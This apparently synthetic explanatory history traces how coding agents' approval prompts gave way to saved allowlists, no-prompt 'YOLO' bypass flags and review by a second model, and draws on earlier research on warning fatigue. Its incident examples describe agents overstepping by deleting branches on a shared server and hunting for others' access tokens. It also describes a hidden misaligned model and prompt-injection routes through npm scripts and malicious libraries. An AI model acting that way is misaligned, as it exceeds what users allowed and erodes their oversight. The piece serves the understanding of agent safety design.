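# How coding and computer-use agents stopped asking people to approve each action

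## How an agent asks for permission, and what the question is for

A coding agent is a program in which an AI model does software work by opening and changing files, running commands and reading the results. In a computer-use agent, the model receives screenshots of a browser or desktop and responds with clicks and keystrokes. Both act on the computer directly, whereas a chatbot only writes text, so a bad command it suggests has no effect unless a person runs it.

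The first coding and computer-use agents, sold from 2023 on, had a simple safeguard: the agent paused before each consequential step, and a person allowed or refused it. This per-action approval has since given way to saved permissions, modes in which the agent never asks, and review by a second AI model in the person's place. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, review by a second model is now the built-in default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to the December 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

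Every coding or computer-use agent runs in a loop. As Anthropic describes it for developers, the software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools, and the model answers with text, tool calls, or both. Each tool call proposes a single action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a file edit, a web request, or a click. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which chooses its next step. The loop ends when the model gives an answer that contains no tool call. A larger job can take dozens of calls. Because the model executes nothing itself, the software can always stop before carrying out a call and show the user a permission prompt, a message asking whether to proceed.

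The user's answer can have serious consequences. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code can use any command its user could run, including tools that install software and publish code.

### One session, step by step

Anthropic's guide for developers uses the example of a request to fix the failing tests in a file called `auth.ts`. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code works correctly.) The session below adds a package installation and a push to that example, and shows how it would run in Manual mode, in which the user approves or rejects each change. The prompts follow from the rules in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*.

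1. The agent runs the tests with the command `npm test` and finds three failures. Most shell commands need approval, so a prompt appears first.
2. It reads `auth.ts` and the file that holds the tests. There is no prompt, because reading inside the project folder needs no approval.
3. It edits `auth.ts`. Prompt.
4. It runs the tests again. Prompt. One test still fails, because the project lacks a library.
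5. It installs the library and runs the tests once more, and they pass. Two prompts.
6. In one combined command it records the change and pushes it to the shared repository, the copy of the code on a server from which colleagues also work. Prompt.

That makes six prompts for a small repair. The prompt for `npm test` shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, a notice that the command requires approval, and a question about whether to proceed. The user has four choices: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that start with `npm test`; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no.

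The "don't ask again" answer creates an allow rule, a saved permission that lets every matching tool call run without a prompt. A set of these rules is an allowlist. Claude Code writes the rule to a settings file, so it applies to all later sessions in the same repository. A user who chooses "don't ask again" at step 1 gets four prompts instead of six. A standing approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends. A bare "no" stops the agent's turn, but if the user adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and the agent continues.

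The six prompts look much alike, but the actions behind them carry different risks. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can undo step 3. Snapshots don't cover pushes, changes to remote databases or deployments. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) bases what it calls an approval gate on this difference. The gate sorts actions by reversibility and impact. It first applies deny rules, which block actions outright, then allow rules, which let low-risk actions through, and leaves the rest to a person. By that measure, the push needs the user's attention much more than the edit does.

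### What the person is supposed to notice

Anthropic's security guidance makes the user "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." The prompt therefore has to both obtain the user's consent and give the user a chance to catch a mistake or an attack.

Consent matters because the original request rarely settles everything. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of an agent preparing to delete all temporary files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, which a request like "fix this bug" does not specify. They argue that a more capable model would not remove the problem, since only the user has the missing information.

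How likely a user is to catch a dangerous action by reading a single command on a screen depends on why the agent is taking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent may take such an action.

Overeager help, the first on the list, happens when the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it set about deleting branches on the shared server. A user who read that command could see the word for deletion and the server's name, and would know at once if they had meant only the local copies. Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. That is harder to spot because searching files looks like ordinary troubleshooting, so the user has to think about whose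 tokens they are.

An honest mistake is even harder to spot from the command alone. The agent might believe that a database is a test copy when other people depend on it. The command would be right if that belief were true, so its wording doesn't reveal the error, and only a reader who knows what the database is for can object. In a similar case, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster. A user who remembers the job's name can catch this, but otherwise will probably trust the agent's choice.

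Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, file or tool result to redirect the agent. The permission prompt may not show the planted text, but it may show the action that results. A command that sends a file of passwords to an unfamiliar web address is suspicious in itself, so a user can refuse it without knowing about the attack. An attack is most likely to succeed when the command doesn't show what it will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration names, so if an earlier edit has changed that script, the prompt still shows the same harmless words. Anthropic counts blanket permissions for package-manager run commands among those that effectively let the agent execute any code.

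The last of the four is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote, when it introduced auto mode, that it did not see this in practice but tested every model for it. A person could stop such a model if the action itself were plainly out of bounds. If the model chose actions that each looked routine, a reader of single commands would have almost nothing to go on, and the description beside the command would be no help, since the agent writes it. (Anthropic withholds these descriptions from its own reviewing model, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.)

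Asking for permission works only if the person reads the request. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar prompts, and rubber-stamping is approving a request without examining it.

### From asking every time to never asking

Anthropic's December 2026 table lists Claude Code's six permission modes, which now cover a wide range. The right-hand column shows how each mode would handle the session above if the user had saved no rules.

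| Mode | What runs without a prompt | The example session |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (`default`) | Reads inside the project folder and other actions that need no approval, such as starting a helper agent | Six prompts |
| Accept edits (`acceptEdits`) | Reads, file edits and common file commands | Five prompts; only the edit goes through unasked |
| Plan (`plan`) | Reads, plus commands that the second model approves where auto mode is available | The agent explores and proposes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user approves it |
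| Auto (`auto`) | Everything, with background safety checks | No routine prompts; the second model may block a step |
| Don't ask (`dontAsk`) | Reads inside the project folder and tools approved in advance | No prompts; the agent can read the files, but the software refuses the tests, the edit and the push |
| Bypass (`bypassPermissions`) | Everything | No prompts and no review |

Accept edits is a form of auto-accept, in which one class of actions runs without approval while others still require it. Developers often call the bypass setting YOLO mode. Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. These are forms of sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. A sandbox limits how far damage can spread, but it doesn't assess whether an action is wise. `dontAsk` also avoids interrupting the user, but it does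 so by refusing any action that would have prompted a question. Anthropic suggests it for automated scripts, where nobody is present to answer.

Rules apply on top of the modes. A deny rule blocks a matching action in every mode, including bypass. Bypass mode still shows a few prompts, including those required by a user's "ask" rules and those for commands that would delete critical folders, though the user can turn off the deletion prompt. Manual mode is still named `default` in the configuration, although most interactive sessions no longer start in it.

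The modes also give the person different roles. A human in the loop must decide before the system can act, while a human on the loop watches it act by itself and can intervene. Everyday use of these phrases is looser. Anthropic tells Claude Code's users "You're part of this loop too", meaning that they can press Escape to cancel a running action or type a correction, which the stricter definitions would call being on the loop. A user can have both roles in one session. In accept-edits mode, they are in the loop for the push and on the loop for the edit. Someone is on the loop only if they are there to watch. The vehicle-autonomy company Nuro runs research agents in auto mode overnight, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and its staff review the finished work in the morning.

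### How approval designs differ

Claude Code's prompt is one design among many. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products, 59 academic papers and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026, and found that 15 of the products ask for approval while the agent runs.

Products differ in what they ask the user to approve. Most ask about a single command or call. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, asks for approval of a plan and later of the finished code change. Other products ask for broader permissions, as OpenAI's Codex does when it needs to act outside its sandbox. Approvals also vary in scope, and can cover one exact command, every use of a tool, a whole plan or an entire session.

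Systems also differ in what triggers a request for permission. Some ask by default before any action that has an effect. Codex lets actions run inside its sandbox and asks before one crosses the sandbox's boundary. Others ask when an action matches a list of dangerous patterns or when its estimated risk passes a threshold. Microsoft's Agent Framework can refer a decision to a person when the agent's confidence is low.

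The simplest permission prompts offer only yes or no. The most common type also lets the user save the answer for later, as with Claude Code's "don't ask again". Wang and colleagues object that each such click expands what the agent may do, and few users later restrict it again. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit the action before approving it.

Whether a person can catch a problem probably depends most on how much the prompt shows. The simplest prompt is a request to allow an action, with no context. Others show the raw text of the command, which helps only people who can read it. More detailed prompts add an explanation of the risk, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new file, or a summary with details on demand. Wang and colleagues found that file edits and plans get the fullest displays, while the approvals that dominate daily use show a raw command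 on a single line.

The survey relies on public documentation. One researcher classified most of the material, and a second spot-checked it. The survey is also partly out of date, because it records no product in which a model checks actions against the user's request, and by December 2026 Claude Code did this by default.

### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Whether people review well is a question about numbers, and two different ones are in circulation. The approval rate is the share of all permission prompts that users approve. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer, human or model, blocks. (Anthropic often reports its complement, the false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that get through.)

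A high approval rate does not by itself imply a low catch rate. Suppose that a fraction *d* of all prompts is dangerous, that the user refuses a fraction *C* of the dangerous ones, which is the catch rate, and a fraction *F* of the harmless ones. Then

approval rate = 1 − [*d* × *C* + (1 − *d*) × *F*].

If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, two users who treat harmless prompts alike will differ in approval rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if one catches every danger and the other catches none. A user who refused only the dangerous prompts would approve 99.9% of all prompts. A user who refused 3% at random would approve 97% and catch about 3% of the dangers.

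Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. In a separate experiment it published that month, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command, and 13.6% of them caught it. Neither figure can substitute for the other, because the Claude Code users were doing their own work, while the testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake.

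## What was known about confirmation prompts before AI agents

People were clicking through permission prompts long before coding agents used them. Windows Vista, released to consumers in January 2007, showed such prompts to millions of people. Whenever a program tried to change the system, for example by installing software or turning off the firewall, Vista's User Account Control (UAC) dimmed the screen and waited for the user to approve or cancel. Microsoft wanted to expose malware and badly written programs before they could do damage. Most computers outside companies had a single account with full administrative rights, so approval took one click.

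In the 2008 post *User Account Control*, Ben Fathi, Microsoft's vice president for core operating-system development, reported that home users with administrator rights approved 89% of confirmation prompts in Windows Vista and 91% after its first service pack. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts presumably concerned harmless software. The post's laboratory result is stronger evidence, because only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing the prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one at all. Fathi worried that people were responding "out of habit due to the large number of prompts".

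Microsoft and other software makers then reduced the number of actions that triggered a prompt. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from half to a third with the service pack. The approval rate rose slightly over the same period, so fewer prompts did not make people more selective.

Few people turned the prompts off, although a magazine editor claimed that most users did so "after mere moments". Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) covered 9 million sessions from late 2007 and reported that UAC was on in 88% of the sessions on consumer machines. This is weak evidence that users approved of the prompts, since Fathi conceded that the off switch was hard to find.

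While developing Windows 7, Microsoft compared two groups of ordinary users on a test version. One group kept Vista's behaviour, with a prompt at every system-level change. The other saw a prompt only when a program, rather than the user, made the change. *Update on UAC* (DeVaan, 2009) reports that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. About 1 in 7 sessions in the first group passed that number, compared with 1 in 24 in the second. The groups did not differ meaningfully in malware infections, but DeVaan gave no group sizes, and there may have been too few infections to reveal a difference. He also noted that clever malware avoids the operations that trigger a prompt. Microsoft made the quieter setting the default. Its *User Account Control (UAC)* (January 2009) describes the four levels on offer, from "Always notify" to "Never notify".

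### Why people stop reading

What developers call approval fatigue combines several problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

People respond less to something that keeps repeating, and this habituation can carry over from one product to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it, presumably because they had clicked through so many licences before. People were less likely to consent when the dialog asked politely or when its button text suggested that the decision was voluntary.

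Browser data show a similar pattern. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox during normal browsing. Many were SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot verify the identity of a site over an encrypted connection. In Chrome, the most common cause was a certificate from an unrecognised issuer. These warnings made up 56% of SSL warnings, and users went ahead 82% of the time. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and users went ahead 57% of the time. Users also clicked through the more common warning faster. About half of those click-throughs happened within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so might surprise at expired certificates, which often turn up on sites that used to work.

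People miss more threats when threats are rare, even when they are looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search images for targets, much as baggage screeners do. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Hospital staff face a similar imbalance. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues logged more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. They checked about 12,700 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. The study did not measure how many emergencies staff missed as a result of the alarms.

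A prompt may also lack the information people need to decide. When Microsoft redesigned the UAC dialog to highlight verified publishers, show where a file came from and ask a clearer question, 83% of participants could say why it had appeared, compared with 13% for the old dialog. These were in-house tests, and people who know why a prompt appeared may still answer it wrongly, but the old wording was clearly part of the problem. Android phones at that time listed an app's permissions just before installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and observed another 25. In both groups 17% paid attention to the list, and only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Putting the explanation behind a link hardly helps, since Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of SSL warnings.

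Refusing a prompt also has a drawback, because the task stops. One Vista user complained of being "asked if I want to do what I just told the computer to do". Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site, compared with 36% of those logging in with their own credentials. People may therefore be more careful in their own work than in an experiment, although they are also under pressure to finish their own work.

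The central concern of research on automation is trust in a system that is usually right. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that designers who automate a process leave the operator to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which little happens. Operators also lose the practice they need to judge whether the machine has gone wrong. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on two related failures. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias means relying on the machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Experts show both. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions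 did not prevent automation bias.

### Warnings that worked

Akhawe and Felt tested whether people ignore all security warnings, as was commonly believed, and found that most users heeded the warning in five of the six cases below.

| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site that spreads malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site (a fake site that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
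| Site whose identity the browser cannot verify (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, but SSL warnings were often false because a misconfigured server also triggers them. An earlier study had found such false warnings on a fifth of the thousand most popular sites that used SSL. Users of both browsers ignored SSL warnings more often than the other two kinds, which was partly sensible.

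One of several possible causes of the gap between the browsers' clickthrough rates on SSL warnings is that Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome asked again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who heeds a warning on one site but visits a second site nine times despite its warning. The clickthrough rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Approval rates for agents have the same weakness, because "don't ask again" removes later approvals from the count.

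Weinberger and Felt observe in *A Week to Remember* (2016) that repeating a warning the user considers false undermines trust in the browser without making anyone safer. But remembering the user's answer also has drawbacks, because people sometimes change their minds and a saved answer can make a single mistake permanent.

The best evidence that a warning's design affects whether people heed it comes from *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015), an experiment that randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to different SSL warnings. People turned back in 30.9% of responses to the old warning. Simpler wording in the old layout raised this only to 32.1%. The same wording in a new layout, with a bright blue button for turning back and the option to proceed hidden behind an "Advanced" link, raised it to 58.3%. After Google released the new warning to everyone,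 the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

The new warning's layout made the safe choice easier, but users did not understand the warning much better. When Felt and colleagues asked survey respondents to choose between two possible consequences of ignoring it, 49.2% chose correctly, about the same as guessing.

Two conditions probably helped this design succeed. Most Chrome users saw one SSL warning a month or fewer, so they had little chance to form a habit. Google could also decide in advance which answer to promote, because turning back from a suspicious site is nearly always safe. Designers of a coding agent's permission prompt can't choose an answer in advance this way, because most of the agent's requests are legitimate and steering users towards "no" would mainly stop useful work.

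### What this predicts for an agent that asks dozens of times a day

A coding agent's prompts bring all five problems together, and each points to a different change in the design.

| Problem | What would help | How it arises with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Fewer prompts, and a different appearance for serious ones | A small repair can produce six similar prompts |
| Rare threats | A filter that removes harmless requests before they reach a person | Nearly every request is harmless |
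| Missing information | A display of what the action will affect and what led to it | Many prompts show a raw command on one line |
| Cost of stopping | Ways to undo an action later, or to continue other work while a question waits | The agent stands idle until the user answers |
| Trust in the system | Checks that don't depend on the agent's own account | The agent is usually right, and it writes the description the user reads |

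In Microsoft's Windows 7 test, people became irritated once they saw more than two confirmation prompts in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent may carry out hundreds of file operations and shell commands on a user's machine. If 50 of an agent's actions a day required approval and one in a thousand of those were dangerous, the user would see a dangerous request about once every 20 working days, with roughly a thousand harmless ones in between.

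The older research suggests that under those conditions users would approve actions at least as often as Vista users did, answer fastest for the most familiar commands, and look for a way to stop the prompts. Technical skill might not make them more careful. In the 2013 browser data, Linux users clicked through Firefox's phishing warnings 34.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. But Linux users were more cautious than Windows users about Chrome's malware warnings, and using Linux is only a rough sign of expertise.

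People might still catch some dangerous commands, because some stand out from the routine ones around them. But none of the older studies measured how many dangerous commands a person catches in a long run of harmless ones.

Better prompts would also run into a limit that Vista's designers faced to a lesser degree. The wording of a command may not reveal what it will run, as with `npm test`. Zhong and colleagues describe a build command that pulls in a malicious library, which then reads the user's private login key. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that the sign of trouble can also lie several steps back, as when an agent sends an approved recipient a file that it had filled with forbidden data. A clearer description of the command would not help in such cases, because the person needs to know what the command will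 do or what went into the file.

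## 2023 to 2025: the first agents ask before each command and offer a way to stop asking

The first AI agents came with instructions for turning off their approval prompts. Auto-GPT, one of the earliest, was an open-source program that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal and let it choose and carry out the steps. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the games and software company Significant Gravitas, released it on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. That spring, a user could approve one step, approve several at once, or start the program in a mode that never asked. Later agents kept this range of choices, but their vendors changed what a user could approve in advance and the names for these options.

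### The open-source agents of 2023

Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* paused after each action, and its README (the instructions published with the code) listed the possible answers. Typing `y` authorised one command, `y -N` authorised the next *N* commands, and `n` closed the program. The user could also type a comment, which the model received as feedback.

The `y -N` answer was cruder than an allow rule because it limited the number of commands but not their kind. Someone who typed `y -10` approved ten commands after seeing at most one, because the model chose each later command only after getting the previous result. Auto-GPT had an allowlist, but for plugins (add-ons written by other people) rather than commands. It loaded listed plugins without a prompt and gave a warning before loading any others.

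Typing the flag `--continuous` after the program's name removed the questions altogether. The README described this mode as "NOT recommended" and "potentially dangerous", because the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise. Running forever was a problem partly because each call to GPT-4 cost money, and the README advised users to set spending limits. It also recommended using a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, for tasks that needed high security.

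The advice against continuous mode fit poorly with the project's stated aim of making GPT-4 "fully autonomous", and one of the README's example commands switched the mode on. An early README, quoted in the LessWrong forum post *auto gpt open sourced disaster*, already included continuous mode with nearly the same warning. That README said the program's purpose was to run businesses and "increase net worth".

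AutoGPT's later user guide kept the warning and described two limits on the agent, neither of which required anyone to read its commands. The option `--continuous-limit` set how many steps the agent could take in continuous mode. A second setting, on by default, restricted the agent's file access to its own folder, and the developers advised against turning it off except in a sandbox.

Open Interpreter, another open-source project from 2023, turns a plain-language request into code and runs it directly on the user's computer. The software developer and blogger Willison (2024) wrote in *open-interpreter* that the program generated Python code and asked for permission before running it.

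Open Interpreter's developers called confirmation "a simple measure that can prevent a lot of accidents" in their safety documentation, but they did not present it as the main safeguard. The first safeguard they named was the model's own training, since GPT-4 would refuse to run a command that deletes everything on a disk. They warned that the smaller models users could run on their own machines had little or no such training, which made the other measures more important. By that reasoning, skipping confirmation is riskiest with a weak local model, because the user has to do most of the checking.

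The safety page nevertheless mentioned in the same paragraph that users could turn off confirmation with the flag `--auto-run` "if you wish". This wording was less alarming than that of Auto-GPT's README. Open Interpreter's README offered a shorter flag, `-y`, and advised caution to anyone who used it. Open Interpreter's *Safe Mode* describes an optional, experimental set of tools whose features include "No Auto Run". Users had to install these tools separately, so ruling out auto-run took more work than turning it on.

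The safety page ended with a disclaimer of responsibility for damage and an instruction to users to understand the code before running it. Users who have switched on `--auto-run` can't follow that instruction, because the code runs before they can read it.

### Cursor's YOLO mode

Cursor is a code editor based on Microsoft's VS Code. Cursor's *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages* (2024), a release note of 24 November, introduced an early agent that could choose which files to consult and use the terminal. On 17 December, Cursor (2024) announced a way to stop the agent's prompts, called Yolo Mode after the slogan "you only live once". Cursor described it in a single line, saying that the agent "can auto-run terminal commands" in this mode, and gave no reason or warning.

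The same release let users who kept the prompts edit a proposed command, so they could correct a mistake instead of refusing the whole action. The agent also began saving its file changes to disk automatically. Cursor's checkpoints, which are saved earlier states of the work, now remained available after the editor restarted, which made it easier to go back.

Users had apparently wanted something like YOLO mode. In the Cursor forum thread *Auto Accept/Run in Composer Agent Mode?*, a user who asked for automatic approval was told that the latest version already had it. Users could set an allowlist of commands to run automatically and a denylist of commands that needed approval, and the software blocked destructive commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, by default. Cursor's YOLO mode was therefore narrower at first than the bypass modes that developers now call by that name.

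Other users wanted controls that these lists could not provide. The person who started the forum thread *Give Cursor Full Control* was tired of pressing Command and Return every time the agent performed a task. They acknowledged the security risk and asked whether they could give the agent full control over chosen files only. They were told that Cursor had no filter by file or folder, and were advised to use the command lists, open only the project in question, save versions of the code regularly and start with small changes.

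Reactions to the new mode in the thread *YOLO Mode is Amazing!* were enthusiastic but mixed. One user let the agent look up the structure of company datasets, change the code to match and commit its own changes, with hardly any intervention. Another compared it to a drunk lion with a flamethrower, but found it fun in an empty test environment. A user with management experience worried about an agent acting under a person's credentials and wanted a full record of what it accessed and edited, because somebody would have to answer to the auditors.

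Someone in the same thread asked whether Cursor could also accept file changes automatically, so that they could "walk away or go to sleep while it works". Another user answered that the agent stopped after 25 calls, so it could run unattended only for a short time. The user could then press "continue" (Cursor, *Agent is ready and UI refresh*, 2025). The limit brought people back to the screen at intervals, but pressing the button didn't approve any particular action. It counted as a new request, so the limit probably had more to do with usage than with safety.

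### More tools, a new name and the end of the denylist

Cursor widened YOLO mode in early 2025. Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh* lists changes from earlier versions, including blocklists that a team could configure for all its members. Version 0.46, released on 19 February, made the agent the editor's default mode and let YOLO mode run MCP tools as well as terminal commands. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect a model to outside services such as databases.) A small update soon afterwards, 0.46.2, let users exclude MCP tools from the mode again, so people who accepted the risk of unapproved commands on their own machine did not also have to accept it for every connected service.

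Cursor's settings became hard to follow. In *Yolo mode not working in Version*, users of version 0.47 found that the allowlist worked only if they left another field, the "auto-run prompt", empty. In *Auto-Run in Agent Mode*, a user of version 0.49.5 had switched auto-run on and cleared the allowlist, expecting every command to run, but Cursor kept asking for approval. The user thought an empty list meant no restrictions, while Cursor treated it as permitting no commands. The opposite mistake would have been much worse, because commands would have run without approval when the user expected to be asked.

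YOLO mode became "auto-run mode" in the same months. A forum reply from the weeks of version 0.48 used both names, "YOLO/Auto-run". On 8 June 2025, after version 1.0 came out, deanrie (2025), in *Where is the YOLO mode configuration in 1.0?*, told a user who could not find the setting that it was now called auto-run mode and had moved to another tab. deanrie gave no reason for the change. The new name described the function neutrally and dropped the old one's hint of recklessness, which had been the closest thing to a warning in the original release note.

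Cursor removed its denylist, a list of forbidden commands, in July 2025. Such lists had not reliably blocked commands, and the advice was to use allowlists instead. The version 1.3 entry in Cursor's *Changelog* presents the removal as a security improvement. In the forum thread *Executes commands without permission*, someone replying to positron, who was using a build dated 23 July, said that Cursor was phasing out the denylist and told the user to compare the settings with the allowlist.

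With an allowlist, the user gets a prompt before any unlisted command runs, whereas a denylist lets unlisted commands run without asking. Users therefore see more prompts with an allowlist, at least until they have listed the commands they use most. In the 2026 copy of its security documentation, Cursor calls the allowlist "best-effort" and warns that bypasses are possible.

Cursor also made the remaining prompts easier to answer. From version 1.5, users could get an operating system notification when the agent finished or needed approval for a command outside the allowlist, so they could work on something else in the meantime. An animated border marked a terminal waiting for an answer. After a user refused a command, the text cursor moved to the text box so they could immediately tell the agent what to do instead. These changes addressed idle agents and interrupted tasks but did not help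 users judge the commands.

Cursor 2.0, released in late 2025, added a new terminal tool without an allowlist. Users who wanted the list back had to turn on a "Legacy Terminal Tool" setting, according to a reply in *Tool/command allow-list gone in 2.0?*. One user called the omission "a very strange product choice". Another pointed out that even inside a sandbox, the agent could commit code they had not yet reviewed. People who had accepted automatic execution still wanted to choose which commands it covered. Cursor later restored the list, and the October 2026 copy of its *Run Modes* page includes Allowlist as one of three modes. The page also describes a separate protection that stops the agent from deleting files automatically, which was one of the denylist's functions in 2024.

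### The command-line agents of 2025

In 2025 developers also started using agents that run in a terminal instead of an editor, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four have a switch that removes the approval prompts. Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026) lists these switches and describes them as versions of the same thing under different names.

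Claude Code users can turn off approval prompts with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Gemini CLI has `--yolo`, and users can also press Ctrl+Y during a session. The shortcut is much easier to use on impulse, after a run of annoying prompts, than a flag the user must type before starting. Copilot CLI has `--allow-all`, also called `--yolo`.

Codex CLI has two switches because it controls when the agent asks separately from what the agent can reach. Docker lists `--full-auto` as the first switch and `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` as the one for users who want to drop the sandbox too. Open Interpreter, now a modified copy of Codex, has the same separation. Real Python's *Open Interpreter* describes three approval policies (`untrusted`, `on-request` and `never`) and three sandbox settings, from read-only to full access. A user can therefore turn off prompts and still keep the agent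 from writing outside the project. Open Interpreter's `--yolo` flag removes both protections, and Real Python describes it as suitable only for throwaway environments.

Docker says developers turn the prompts off because each one interrupts other work, many of the tasks are routine, and an agent that keeps stopping can't finish a long job alone. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that the safeguard belongs in the agent's environment. But its description of the nuisance matches what Cursor's users had written on the forum a year and a half earlier.

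The table compares the products. The switches in the last four rows are those Docker listed in September 2026. Docker does not describe how these products behaved at launch, so several cells are unconfirmed.

| Product | Date | Default | First way to ask less | Way never to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT | 30 March 2023 | Asks at every action | `y -N`, which approves the next *N* commands | `--continuous` |
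| Open Interpreter | 2023 | Asks before code runs | Unconfirmed | `--auto-run` or `-y` |
| Cursor's agent | 24 November 2024 | Asks before terminal commands | Yolo Mode with command lists, 17 December 2024 | "Run Everything", a name in use by version 2.0 |
| Claude Code | 2025 | Asks before file edits and most shell commands | Unconfirmed | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` |
| Codex CLI | 2025 | Unconfirmed | `--full-auto` | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` |
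| Gemini CLI | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | `--yolo`, or Ctrl+Y during a session |
| Copilot CLI | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | `--allow-all` or `--yolo` |

Cursor is the only product whose dated release notes show the order of events. It released the agent first and added the switch about three weeks later. Auto-GPT had its continuous mode within weeks of its release, if not from the start. Whether the other five products launched with the switch or added it later is unconfirmed. Auto-GPT users could run an agent without any approval some 20 months before Cursor's announcement. Docker writes that YOLO mode appeared first in Cursor and then in Claude Code, which may be true of the nickname.

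### Where the warnings went

The vendors never settled on one way to warn people. Auto-GPT gave its mode a bland name and put the warning in the instructions, where a user who copied the example command might not see it. Anthropic and OpenAI put the word "dangerously" in the flag itself, so anyone who types the flag in full has to type the warning. But people stop noticing the word if they type it every day or save the flag in a shortcut, just as they stop noticing a familiar prompt. A `--yolo` flag is quicker to type and makes the risk sound like a joke.

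Cursor's wording became plainer over time. The name "Run Everything" describes what the mode does, while "Yolo" and "auto-run" were less exact because they covered a mode that still held some commands back. The 2024 release note had no warning, but the 2026 security documentation tells users never to use Run Everything, because it skips all safety checks. Cursor still offers the mode, and *Run Modes* recommends it to people who "accept the risk and want zero prompts".

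The vendors were more consistent in making users responsible for the consequences. Auto-GPT's users ran continuous mode at their own risk, Open Interpreter's developers accepted no responsibility for damage, and Cursor lets users enable automatic approval if they accept the risk. The vendors advised against turning the prompts off but made it easy to do.

Some users came to expect that choice. In February 2026, a user of Antigravity, Google's code editor, still got confirmation dialogs after setting every available option to proceed automatically. Their post, *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode* (2026), asked Google for a single setting, modeled on Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, that would remove all the dialogs. It argued that experienced users who understood the risks should be allowed to take them.

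## 2025 to mid-2026: what users did with the prompts

The Cursor and Antigravity users who asked for fewer prompts were annoyed enough to post on a forum, so their complaints don't show how most people behaved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, drew on broader evidence from millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%.

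Anthropic took the gradual rise as a sign of accumulating trust, but users with many sessions may differ from those with few in other ways. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These users may have wanted fewer interruptions from the beginning. Anthropic also noted that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from people finding the setting they had always preferred.

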